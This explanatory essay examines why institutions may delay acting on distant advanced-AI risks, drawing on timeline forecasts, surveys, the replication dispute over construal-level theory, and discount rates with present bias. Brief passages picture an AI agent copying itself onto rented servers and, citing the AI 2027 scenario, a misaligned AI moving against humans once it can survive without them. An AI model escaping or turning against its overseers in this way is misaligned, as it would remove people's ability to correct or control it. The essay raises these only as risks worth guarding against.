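# Temporal distance and the willingness of institutions to act on advanced AI risks

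## What distance in time means for AI risk

Temporal distance is how far in the future an event lies. It matters to AI governance because many of the harms that researchers fear most have not happened yet. These harms, which include loss of human control, large-scale misuse and mass unemployment, would come from systems more capable than today's. Forecasters expect such systems anywhere from 2027 to after 2050, but institutions that adopt safeguards give up money, votes or market share now.

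Decisions about advanced AI risks fall to institutions, such as legislatures, agencies, companies and foundations, which decide by rules, roles and budgets. Distance in time may make them less willing to act, which is a mistake in some cases but not others. A foundation that holds back a grant for two years because it expects better research methods has a reason to wait. A foundation that planned the grant for this year, still thinks the plan is right and postpones it again shows present bias, which is extra weight on the immediate present that leads people to put off what they had planned to do. An outsider sees only an unmade grant in either case. A commitment device, which is a rule that an institution adopts now to penalize later inaction or make it harder, would help the foundation that keeps postponing but could hurt the one with good reason to wait.

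### Late, uncertain and unfamiliar

People call a risk distant when they expect it far in the future, when its timing is unknown, or when it is unlike anything they have lived through. A risk can be distant in one of these senses without the others, and each affects decisions differently.

How soon institutions need to act on a distant harm depends on both its date and the lead time, the years between starting a safeguard and having it ready. If a harm is ten years away, work on a safeguard that takes two years to build could start as late as eight years from now, but one that takes twelve years would be ready two years too late even if work began today.

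When a date is uncertain, the median forecast can mislead. By August 2025, 1,741 people had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Their median was July 2032, but the middle half of the combined forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. If a government had started work that month on a safeguard that takes five years to prepare, it would have been ready in August 2030. By this forecast, the chance of the AI system arriving first was between a quarter and a half, even though the median date was about two years after the safeguard would be ready. By mid-March 2026, the median had moved only to September 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of the forecast.

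How unfamiliar an outcome seems has little to do with how soon it is expected. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The economists' forecasts for the American economy were fairly close to one another and to recent trends, and their reasons included historical base rates. When asked to assume that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they considered a wider range of outcomes plausible. Losing control of an AI system has less precedent than a burst of economic growth, so a person may accept a forecast of 2028 and still find the harm remote. Waiting to learn from experience is also a poor plan if the first accident is the catastrophe, though it is a better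 one if smaller accidents come first.

### Felt distance, worry and support

Forecast distance is the number of years a forecast puts between now and an event. Felt distance is how far off the event seems to a particular person, and it can differ between two people who accept the same forecast. Felt distance is the time dimension of psychological distance, which is how far something seems from the self, here and now. An AI accident may seem far away in any of four dimensions, which are time (2045 rather than next month), space (a power grid on another continent), social relation (strangers, or people not yet born) and likelihood (an improbable event). Construal-level theory links psychological distance to construal level, which is how abstractly or concretely a person pictures an event.

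Survey answers rarely isolate one dimension of psychological distance. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of American adults in 2023 whom AI might harm. They found that 74.7% agreed it may be harmful to future generations, 70.4% to people in the USA and 58.7% to "me personally". These differences may reflect psychological distance, with respondents placing the danger on other people, but they also partly follow from logic, since anyone who expects harm to themselves must also expect harm to people in the USA. Future generations will probably live with more capable systems, so the higher figure for them may be a realistic forecast.

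Anthis and colleagues also measured three things that headlines tend to merge into "the public is worried": judgements of probability, apprehension and policy support. In a supplementary wave in mid-2023, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, which is a judgement of probability. Concern that AI might end the human race, expressed by 51.5%, is closer to apprehension, or felt worry about a harm. Policy support, meaning stated approval of a law, budget or restriction, was much higher than either, with 71.0% backing government regulation to slow AI development. At least about a fifth of the sample must have supported the regulation without reporting concern about extinction, though they may have worried about jobs or fraud instead. Wording also matters, because 37% opposed such regulation when researchers asked about opposition, according to the Sentience Institute, which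 runs the survey, and the shares for and against therefore add up to 108%.

Attitudes do not always lead to action. Anthis and colleagues give the example of online privacy, which people care about but do little to protect. They do not conclude that attitudes have no effect, because many people also vote for recycling mandates in places where few recycled voluntarily before. But even a restriction with solid majority support has to get through a legislature or a boardroom before an institution acts on it by spending money, putting a rule into force or holding back a product.

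### From forecast to decision

Several steps lie between a forecast and an institution's response. Forecasters name a date, and people who hear it form a sense of how far off it is. That sense of distance may change their valuation of the harm, meaning how much they would give up now to prevent it. It may also change how much they worry, which can rise or fall independently of valuation. Economists express the effect of delay on valuation as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future benefit or harm loses weight in a decision. Valuation and worry may then lead to public demand, in the form of votes, letters and campaigns. Officials make decisions under pressure from that demand and from others with nearer deadlines. They seldom decide alone, so a committee, board or cabinet has to merge its members' views into a budget, a rule or a delay.

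Each link between felt distance and institutional action needs its own evidence. An experiment showing that a vivid text makes 2045 feel closer, for example, does not show that the text would change a budget. Caution is also warranted because people can agree on when highly capable AI will arrive and still want different policies. In the study by Karger and colleagues, experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they held different beliefs about what such AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected it at different times. Only 13.7% of the economists supported a job guarantee, which the general public favoured.

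The steps need not happen in order, either. A company's leaders can read a forecast directly, with no voters in between. Decisions also affect the dates being forecast, since a deliberate slowdown would delay advanced AI systems.

### Who expects advanced AI, and when

Expert forecasts now differ by more than twenty years, in part because they refer to different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave far shorter dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In October, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according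 to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* uses the criteria of a public forecasting site, which begin with a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

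| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis in Tom's Guide, October | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring | AI completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 |
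| Volunteer forecasters in the Longterm Wiki copy, March | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other tests | September 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050, if before 2100 |

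The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%. The definition is also strict, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date for years after AI had transformed the rest.

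The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its three groups expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though 18 months of progress is weak evidence about the 2040s.

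The shortest timelines are also weak evidence because they change a great deal. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A 2026 update from the group shortened its timelines slightly. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even their most aggressive model. Their simple extrapolations from there give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They say they published in haste and that the METR report was their biggest single source of evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were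 anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure of 1.3 would be much less surprising given the earlier forecasts.

Company leaders are better informed than most about when AGI might arrive, but they also have an interest in the answer. In December 2025, Hassabis still put it five to ten years away. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. In November 2026, his colleague Shane Legg raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

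Some forecasts give a date without defining the event. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can score this prediction because Benaich doesn't define AGI. Disagreement among researchers about whether AGI already exists supports this objection. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, a small sample, and 22.3% thought that it does, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

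Public forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, the median estimate among Americans who expected these systems at all was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. That was much sooner than experts expected. The Sentience Institute compared the public's answers with a forecasting-site median of August 2032 for AGI and with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. But the public survey gave respondents no definitions, and they placed AGI three years before "human-level AI", so many probably took "general intelligence" to mean a modest level of ability.

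Swedes who answered a more demanding question in 2024 seemed to have much lower expectations of AI. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) found that 28.4% of 1,026 respondents thought AI would eventually do all types of jobs as well as humans, and the typical date was more than 20 years away. More respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

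In the newest data, the American public gives later dates than the experts do, by seven years for the eight-hour software tasks. This is weak evidence that the public has changed its mind since 2023, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a date on a specific benchmark, and its public panel consists largely of engaged people who had already taken part in research.

These dates are for capabilities, and harm can come earlier or later. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035, some fifteen years before the experts' midpoint for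 AGI. They thought first of errors in critical infrastructure and of cyberattacks, neither of which requires AGI.

The largest harms from AI may come well after the capability that makes them possible. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. About half of the century's risk therefore falls after 2050. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before then. The gap is shorter in the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Even a safeguard that is ready in 2029 might come too late, because people might already have handed over control that they could not take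 back.

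## How distance changes the way people picture a risk

One person may picture an AI catastrophe as humanity losing control of AI, and another as an AI agent copying itself onto rented servers while engineers look for the account that pays for them. The first picture is abstract (a high construal level) and the second is concrete (a low construal level). Construal-level theory predicts that people picture more distant events more abstractly, and that this changes what they choose. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the theory from the late 1990s, and other researchers have since tested it in hundreds of experiments. But when Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested the first prediction on 11,775 people in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, they found that distance had almost no effect on how abstractly people pictured events.

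### From distance to choice

Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* (2003) links distance to choice in three steps. First, people think more abstractly about distant events, picturing an event next year by its purpose and main features, and the same event tomorrow by its details. Second, thinking abstractly makes them give more weight to desirability (how much reaching a goal would be worth) and less to feasibility (how easy it is to reach). Third, they choose by those weights. Someone who agrees in January to give a talk in December thinks mostly about the topic at first, and by December mostly about the slides and the train.

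Distance can therefore make an option look better or worse. A person may like the idea of helping others but dislike the thought of handing a stranger a dollar on the New York subway late at night. The theory predicts that the act will seem more attractive when it is a year away. A glance at a neighbour's exam paper sounds worse when it is described abstractly as cheating, so it should seem worse from a distance. In ordinary discounting, by contrast, delay only reduces the weight of a benefit or harm.

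Trope and Liberman think the habit of picturing distant events in general terms comes from everyday experience. Details of a distant event are usually unknown, and people can often put off a decision until they learn more, so it makes sense to start with the general idea. They think people mistakenly keep the habit when they already have the details and must decide now.

In a 1998 study, Liberman and Trope asked students at Tel Aviv University to choose one course assignment to do at once and another to do nine weeks later. Some assignments were easy because the readings were in Hebrew, the students' own language, and others were hard because the readings were in English. The topics were either interesting (romantic love) or dull (the history of social psychology). Students gave up interest for ease in the immediate assignment but did the reverse for the later one, even though they had a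 week for each assignment and could not change their minds.

In another of the 1998 studies, people said how many hours they would spend on various activities, such as studying, paid work and watching television. Their plans added up to 67.5 hours for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away. People who planned more academic work for the following week tended to plan less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42), but for the distant week the two were almost unrelated (0.09). They seem to have planned each distant activity as if it would not take time from the others.

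In a 2002 study of gambles, Sagristano, Trope and Liberman found a similar pattern. They offered 20 bets, with chances of winning from 10% to 90%, and chose the prizes so that likely small wins and unlikely large ones were worth the same on average. People who were to play that day bid most for the likely small prizes, while those who were to play two months later bid most for the unlikely large ones. Trope and Liberman explain this by treating the prize as the goal and the odds as a matter of feasibility.

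Construal-level theory was first about distance in time. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) extended it to physical distance, social distance and how unlikely an event is. They argued that all four kinds of distance make people think more abstractly and have similar effects on what people predict, prefer and do.

### How researchers measure abstraction

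The most common measure of how abstractly people think is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 activities and gives two descriptions of each, a concrete one about how a person does it and an abstract one about why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". For "joining the army", they are "signing up" and a description about the nation's defence (Freitas, Langsam and colleagues, 2008). The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person picks.

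In the 1998 study that Calderon and colleagues later repeated, 32 people completed a version with 19 of the activities. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year. The next-year group chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the next-year group would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the tomorrow group about 74% of the time. With so few participants, the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.66).

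The form covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. People also think abstractly when they use broad categories. Liberman, Sagristano and Trope measured this by asking people to sort 38 objects into groups for events such as a camping trip. They used fewer groups when the event was months away than when it was on the coming weekend.

### Two opposite predictions about AI

The theory predicts strong support in principle for preventing a distant AI harm. Keeping advanced AI under human control is a desirable goal, and most objections to particular ways of doing so concern feasibility, such as who would inspect the data centres, which products companies would have to delay and who would pay. If distance makes those objections less prominent, people should approve of the goal more readily when the harm is decades away. The 71% of Americans who told Anthis and colleagues that they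 backed regulation to slow AI development may have been thinking mainly of the goal. If so, some of that support would disappear once a bill set out the inspections, delays and costs.

The gambling study suggests another reason for support. If people give more weight to the stakes and less to the odds when an outcome is distant, a small chance of catastrophe should worry them more when it is twenty years away than when it is two. But the participants bid for prizes, and people may treat losses differently.

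The theory also predicts weak planning, because people who think little about feasibility have no reason to ask who would build a safeguard or how long it would take. If ministers planned a budget five years ahead the way those participants planned their week, they could make room for an AI inspectorate and every other project, and discover only when the year arrived that the money was short. Abstract thinking may also reduce urgency. *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reports four studies in which thinking about why they would do something led people to see a later date as more suitable for doing it. Such delays would do the most damage to safeguards with long lead times.

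High approval and slow action would fit construal level theory, but also several rival explanations. Voters may support a law but care more about something else. Officials may have good reason to leave a safeguard's details open if the systems it has to control do not exist yet. To show that construal level is responsible, researchers would need to measure how abstractly people picture the harm and check that this accounts for both the approval and the delay.

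From about 2008, the economist Robin Hanson informally extended the theory on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He distinguishes a "near" mode of thought, which people use for practical decisions, from a "far" mode, in which they are more idealistic and more concerned with how they look to others. Expressing high ideals about the distant future requires little sacrifice, so people can do it to make a good impression and then act on their ordinary interests when the time comes. For example, a legislator might speak about human extinction in far mode but vote on the inspectorate's budget in near mode. Hanson argued this in essays and did not run experiments as Trope and Liberman did. His argument depends partly on the link between distance and abstraction, but the desire to look good with little sacrifice could produce the same hypocrisy without that link.

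### Testing the first step

For years the evidence that distance makes people think more abstractly looked strong. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found medium-sized effects, both on abstraction and on its consequences for judgement and behaviour. They concluded that the effects held across time, researchers and settings.

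However, a meta-analysis inherits the faults of its studies, and most of these studies were small. The median sample in experiments on distance and abstraction was 70 people. With 35 in each group, a difference has to reach nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. So if journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be large even when the true effect is tiny.

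According to Calderon and colleagues, a 2024 preprint by Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2015 meta-analysis with statistical models that allow for selective publication, and the estimated effect of distance on abstraction fell to near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. Schimmack had already reported a similar excess of significant results in a polemical 2022 blog post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*. Corrections for selective publication depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, so a large new experiment is better evidence.

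Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments as a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions took part between July 2023 and October 2024. The experiment on time copied the 1998 study, and the one on space copied a 2006 study by Fujita and colleagues. The team found no suitable original studies to copy for social distance and likelihood, so it adapted the same designs. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form.

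| Distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | New effect (d), with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social relation | Activities of a similar or a dissimilar person | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
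| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance of having to help a friend move | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but about an eleventh of its original size. Participants who imagined next year described an average of 9.41 of the 19 activities abstractly, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. A randomly chosen member of the next-year group would outscore one from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, barely above chance. The new confidence interval lies entirely below the original one. A study would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and no earlier experiment on distance and abstraction came close to that chance.

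Even this small effect is inconsistent across the 19 activities. Five showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

The effect of social distance was larger but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and a flaw in the questionnaire explains it. Abstract descriptions, such as "securing the house", tend to sound more positive than concrete ones, such as "putting a key in the lock". When Calderon and colleagues asked a separate group to compare the paired descriptions, the group rated the abstract ones 0.75 standard deviations more positive. In the main experiment, a British woman of 24 might have imagined either Hannah, 26 and much like her, or Paul, 44 and with little in common with her. Participants described people like themselves more favourably, and so more abstractly. After the researchers adjusted for how positive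 each description sounded, the effect of social distance vanished (d = 0.006).

The same flaw does not explain the weak effect of time, which rose only to 0.12 after the correction. Still, any older experiment that used the form may have measured a preference for pleasant descriptions along with abstraction.

The two studies that Calderon and colleagues repeated may have been unrepresentative. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the Budapest conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports replications of 20 published studies chosen at random. Each replication had 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2 at most. The conference summary gives little detail about the individual studies,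 but a few poor replications would be unlikely to explain so many failures.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory answered Calderon and colleagues in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that the project included many inattentive participants and people who were not answering in their native language. They also criticize the translations and say the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded.

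The complaint about attention has some basis. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants could not say afterwards when the imagined activities were set. But when Calderon and colleagues left those people out, the effect was still 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. Inattention would also have to be very common to hide a large effect. If inattentive people answer the same way in both groups, more than 90% of the sample would have to be inattentive to shrink a true effect of 0.92 to 0.08. The original estimate of 0.92 was probably too high, so a fairer comparison is 0.23, the low end of the range that the 2015 meta-analysis gave after correcting for bias. Shrinking that effect to 0.08 would still require about two-thirds of the sample to be inattentive.

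Poor translation should have made the results differ from place to place, with stronger effects where the wording was good. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country or language made a difference, and the results varied between laboratories about as much as chance would predict. This does less to answer the point about non-native speakers, because every laboratory may have had some.

The defenders are partly right about the manipulation checks. Calderon and colleagues asked people from the other three experiments how distant "something taking place" tomorrow or next year felt, but did not ask participants how distant their own imagined activities felt. Next year felt further away by 0.98 standard deviations, so the wording does convey distance, but this does not prove that people kept the date in mind while they worked through 19 activities. However, "tomorrow" and "next year" also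 produced the large effect in 1998, so if those words are too weak, that result needs another explanation.

Criticism of the questionnaire applies equally to the older evidence, because the questionnaire was the most widely used measure of abstraction in the literature. In Calderon and colleagues' pretests, it was the only one of five measures that worked as intended on a computer. When they directly told people to think abstractly or concretely, scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations, so the questionnaire can detect a change in abstraction, at least of the how-and-why kind. Calderon and colleagues accept that it misses other kinds, and they cite research by Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in which a modified version may have produced larger and more reliable effects of time.

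In the commentary, a reanalysis and a new replication also show that temporal distance raises abstraction. Calderon and colleagues found this effect too, so the dispute is mostly about its size. A better measure might bring the effect up to about 0.2, but that would still be a weak basis for explaining why governments neglect a risk.

Neither side has tested anything much like a distant AI harm. The form lists activities such as paying the rent and having a cavity filled, and the longest delay was a year. The participants had a mean age of about 22, and many took part for course credit. Decades might increase abstraction more than a year does, and Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap in distance mattered. But in the newer data, laboratories where the difference in distance felt larger did not find larger effects.

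### Distance and decisions

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance changes abstraction, and deliberately left out its effects on decisions. The findings on students' choice of assignments and on bids for gambles could therefore hold even if the theory's explanation for them is wrong. For example, people might ignore the difficulty of a distant task because they expect to be less busy by then, without picturing it any more abstractly. But those findings come from the same literature of small studies. Most earlier attempts to replicate the theory's findings dealt with judgements and behaviour, and their results were mixed, null or in the wrong direction.

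Research on climate change raises similar doubts about a popular use of the theory, which is to make a threat seem closer so that people will act. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025) reports little evidence that this works on its own. Many of the supporting studies are correlational, so their results may arise because caring about climate change makes it seem closer.

Distance may affect decisions more directly through emotion. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* combined 230 effects and found that a distant perspective weakened emotion by about half a standard deviation. The reduction was larger for basic emotions, which usually include fear, than for self-conscious ones such as guilt. Making people think abstractly had a much smaller effect on basic emotions (0.2 standard deviations). Distance might therefore reduce apprehension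 about AI without making people picture it more abstractly. Correcting for selective publication may shrink these averages, as it did the 2015 ones.

Researchers can directly test whether changing the expected date of advanced AI changes what people want institutions to do, which is the practical question for AI policy. One experiment on AI timelines, which drew on construal-level theory, took this approach. The answer does not depend on whether people describe actions in abstract terms, such as calling locking a door "securing the house."

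## What delay does to the case for acting

Someone who pictures a harm in 2040 as vividly as one next month may still have good reason to spend less on preventing the later one. Money an institution keeps today can earn a return, people in 2040 may be richer, and research may turn up a cheaper safeguard. Delay is a bias only when it exceeds what these reasons justify, so anyone who accuses an institution of neglecting the future needs a way to work out how much delay is reasonable.

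### Discounting at a constant rate

Economists typically weigh future harms by exponential discounting, which divides the size of a harm t years away by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 3.5%, a harm keeps 71% of its weight if it is 10 years away and 36% if it is 30 years away. At 7%, those figures fall to 51% and 13%. A government that discounts at 3.5% should therefore be willing to pay up to £71 million today to prevent a certain loss of £100 million in ten years.

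People who discount the future at a constant rate, known as exponential discounting, do not change their plans merely because time passes. If officials in 2026 judge that a safeguard planned for 2030 is worthwhile, they will still think so in 2030 unless they have learned something or circumstances have changed. Exponential discounting can justify giving distant harms a low priority, but not making the same plan every year and then putting it off.

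Some governments publish the discount rates that their officials must use. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the British government's manual for appraising proposals. It covers regulations as well as public spending, so it would apply to both a licensing law for AI companies and an inspectorate's budget. The British rate used to be 3.5%, falling to 3.0% for effects 31 to 75 years away and 2.5% after that, according to HM Treasury. In the October 2026 Budget, the Chancellor confirmed a cut in the main rate to 3%, the University of York (2026) announced. The Treasury wanted transport, housing and social infrastructure to be assessed more fairly, Parashuraman reported for Reuters.

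American agencies follow Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), when they discount a rule's future costs and benefits. A 2023 revision introduced a 2% discount rate, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, agencies calculate a rule's value at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate is for effects on consumption and the 7% rate is for effects on investment, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which argues for the 2% rate on behalf of future generations.

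| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Proposed British rate for protection against severe shocks to society | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2% | American revision of 2023, since withdrawn | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 3% | British rate since October 2026, and the lower American rate | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 3.5% | Previous British rate | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 7% | Higher American rate | 0.51 | 0.13 |

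The British cut followed *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), by the economists Freeman and Groom. They start with 0.5% for pure impatience and add 1.25 × 1.5%. The 1.5% is the yearly growth they expect in consumption per person, and the 1.25 measures how quickly an extra pound matters less as people get richer. They subtract 0.5 percentage points because the chance of an economic disaster makes saving more valuable. The result is 1.875%, which they round to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey. They then add one percentage point for risk, because ordinary public projects tend to pay off most when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least.

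Only half a percentage point of the 3% discount rate therefore reflects a preference for the present. Discounting for that preference alone, a harm 30 years away would keep 86% of its weight.

The rest of the discount rate is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe. Economic growth is a reason to discount a harm if the victims will be richer than people are today, but a catastrophe could leave them much poorer. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of only 1.5% for projects whose benefits come mainly in severe downturns, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. Protecting the power grid against AI-assisted sabotage seems to qualify. Help for people who lose their jobs to AI fits less well, because unemployment could rise while the economy booms. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University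 of York.

Expecting fast AI progress can also raise the discount rate. If AI made consumption grow by 5% a year, impatience and growth alone would give a rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 5% = 6.75%, and an ordinary benefit ten years away would keep only 0.52 of its weight. Expecting such a boom is a reason to value a new railway less, but not to care less about a disaster that would end the boom. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard rate for the largest projects, partly because these may change the growth rate itself. They recommend analysing directly how each project would affect people's welfare. A national slowdown of AI development would probably count as one of these projects.

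### Why discounting explains little of the inaction

Over short periods, none of these discount rates reduces a harm's weight very much. A harm five years away keeps 86% of its weight at a 3% rate and 71% at a 7% rate. The rate would have to be about 26% for a harm ten years away to lose nine-tenths of its weight.

Suppose that a £1 billion programme would lower the chance of a £500 billion loss in ten years by one percentage point. The expected benefit is £5 billion, which is worth £3.7 billion today at a 3% discount rate and £2.5 billion at 7%, so the benefit exceeds the cost at either rate. If the programme lowered the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be less than the cost at either rate. A minister who rejects the programme on its merits must doubt that the risk is large or that the programme would reduce it. The minister may also be responding to pressures that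 this calculation leaves out, including voters' reasons for discounting the future.

The later someone expects advanced AI, the more the choice of discount rate matters. A harm in 2050, the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, keeps 0.49 of its weight at 3% but only 0.20 at 7%. Freeman and Groom recommend rates that fall after 30 years. Under their rates, a harm in 2100 has a weight of 0.14 for ordinary projects and 0.41 for protection against severe shocks. Since the same institute's experts placed about half of this century's risk of an AI catastrophe after 2050, an agency that chose the wrong rates could undervalue long-lasting safeguards by a factor of two or three.

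### Plans that keep slipping

Present bias differs from a high discount rate. Economists usually model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson made popular in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). An outcome now has a weight of 1, and one t years away has a weight of β × δ^t. The yearly factor δ represents ordinary discounting, with 0.97 equivalent to a rate of about 3% a year. The factor β, which is below 1 for a person with present bias, reduces the weight of every later outcome by the same proportion, whether it is one year away or fifty.

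Suppose an agency with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.97 can build a safeguard that costs 10 and brings a benefit of 18 ten years after the agency acts. If it acts today, the cost counts in full but the benefit is worth only 0.7 × 0.97^10 × 18 = 9.3, so the agency refuses. If it acts next year, the cost is discounted too. Today the agency values that cost at 0.7 × 0.97 × 10 = 6.8 and the benefit at 0.7 × 0.97^11 × 18 = 9.0, so it plans to build the safeguard next year. But when next year arrives, the cost is immediate and the agency again compares 9.3 with 10, so it postpones the safeguard another year. Without present bias, the benefit would be worth 13.3 today and the agency would start at once.

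How much damage this does depends on whether the agency foresees its own delays. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), distinguish naive people, who believe they will stick to their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee that they will not. A sophisticated agency might delay a safeguard with a benefit above 19.4 for some years, but not forever, because it would see that endless delay means losing the benefit. A naive agency always compares acting now with acting next year, and waiting a year seems to sacrifice very little of the benefit while making the cost much easier to bear. With the same β and δ, it would keep postponing any safeguard with a benefit below about 207, more than twenty times its cost.

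Moderate present bias can explain why people neglect very valuable safeguards, but only if they sincerely believe each year that they will act in the next one. If an institution has never planned to act, its inaction needs a different explanation.

Even a sophisticated agency, which knows about the problem, would refuse today to pay for the safeguard worth 18. It would, however, welcome a commitment device that forced it to act next year, because from today's point of view such a rule would be worth 9.0 − 6.8 = 2.2.

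The value of 0.7 for β is only an illustration. Economists have mostly estimated present bias from individuals choosing between sums of money or amounts of tedious work, often over days or weeks. An agency's plans may instead slip because an election replaced the people who made them, or because of how a committee combines its members' discount rates.

Repeated postponement does not prove present bias, because an institution may have learned something new each time. Minutes and budget papers can help to show whether it did, if they record what decision-makers were waiting for and what they had learned by the next meeting. However, people can also invent a reason for a delay they wanted anyway.

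### Starting before the date is known

The example assumed that the agency could act as effectively next year as this year. With advanced AI, the harm may arrive while an institution is waiting or still building the safeguard.

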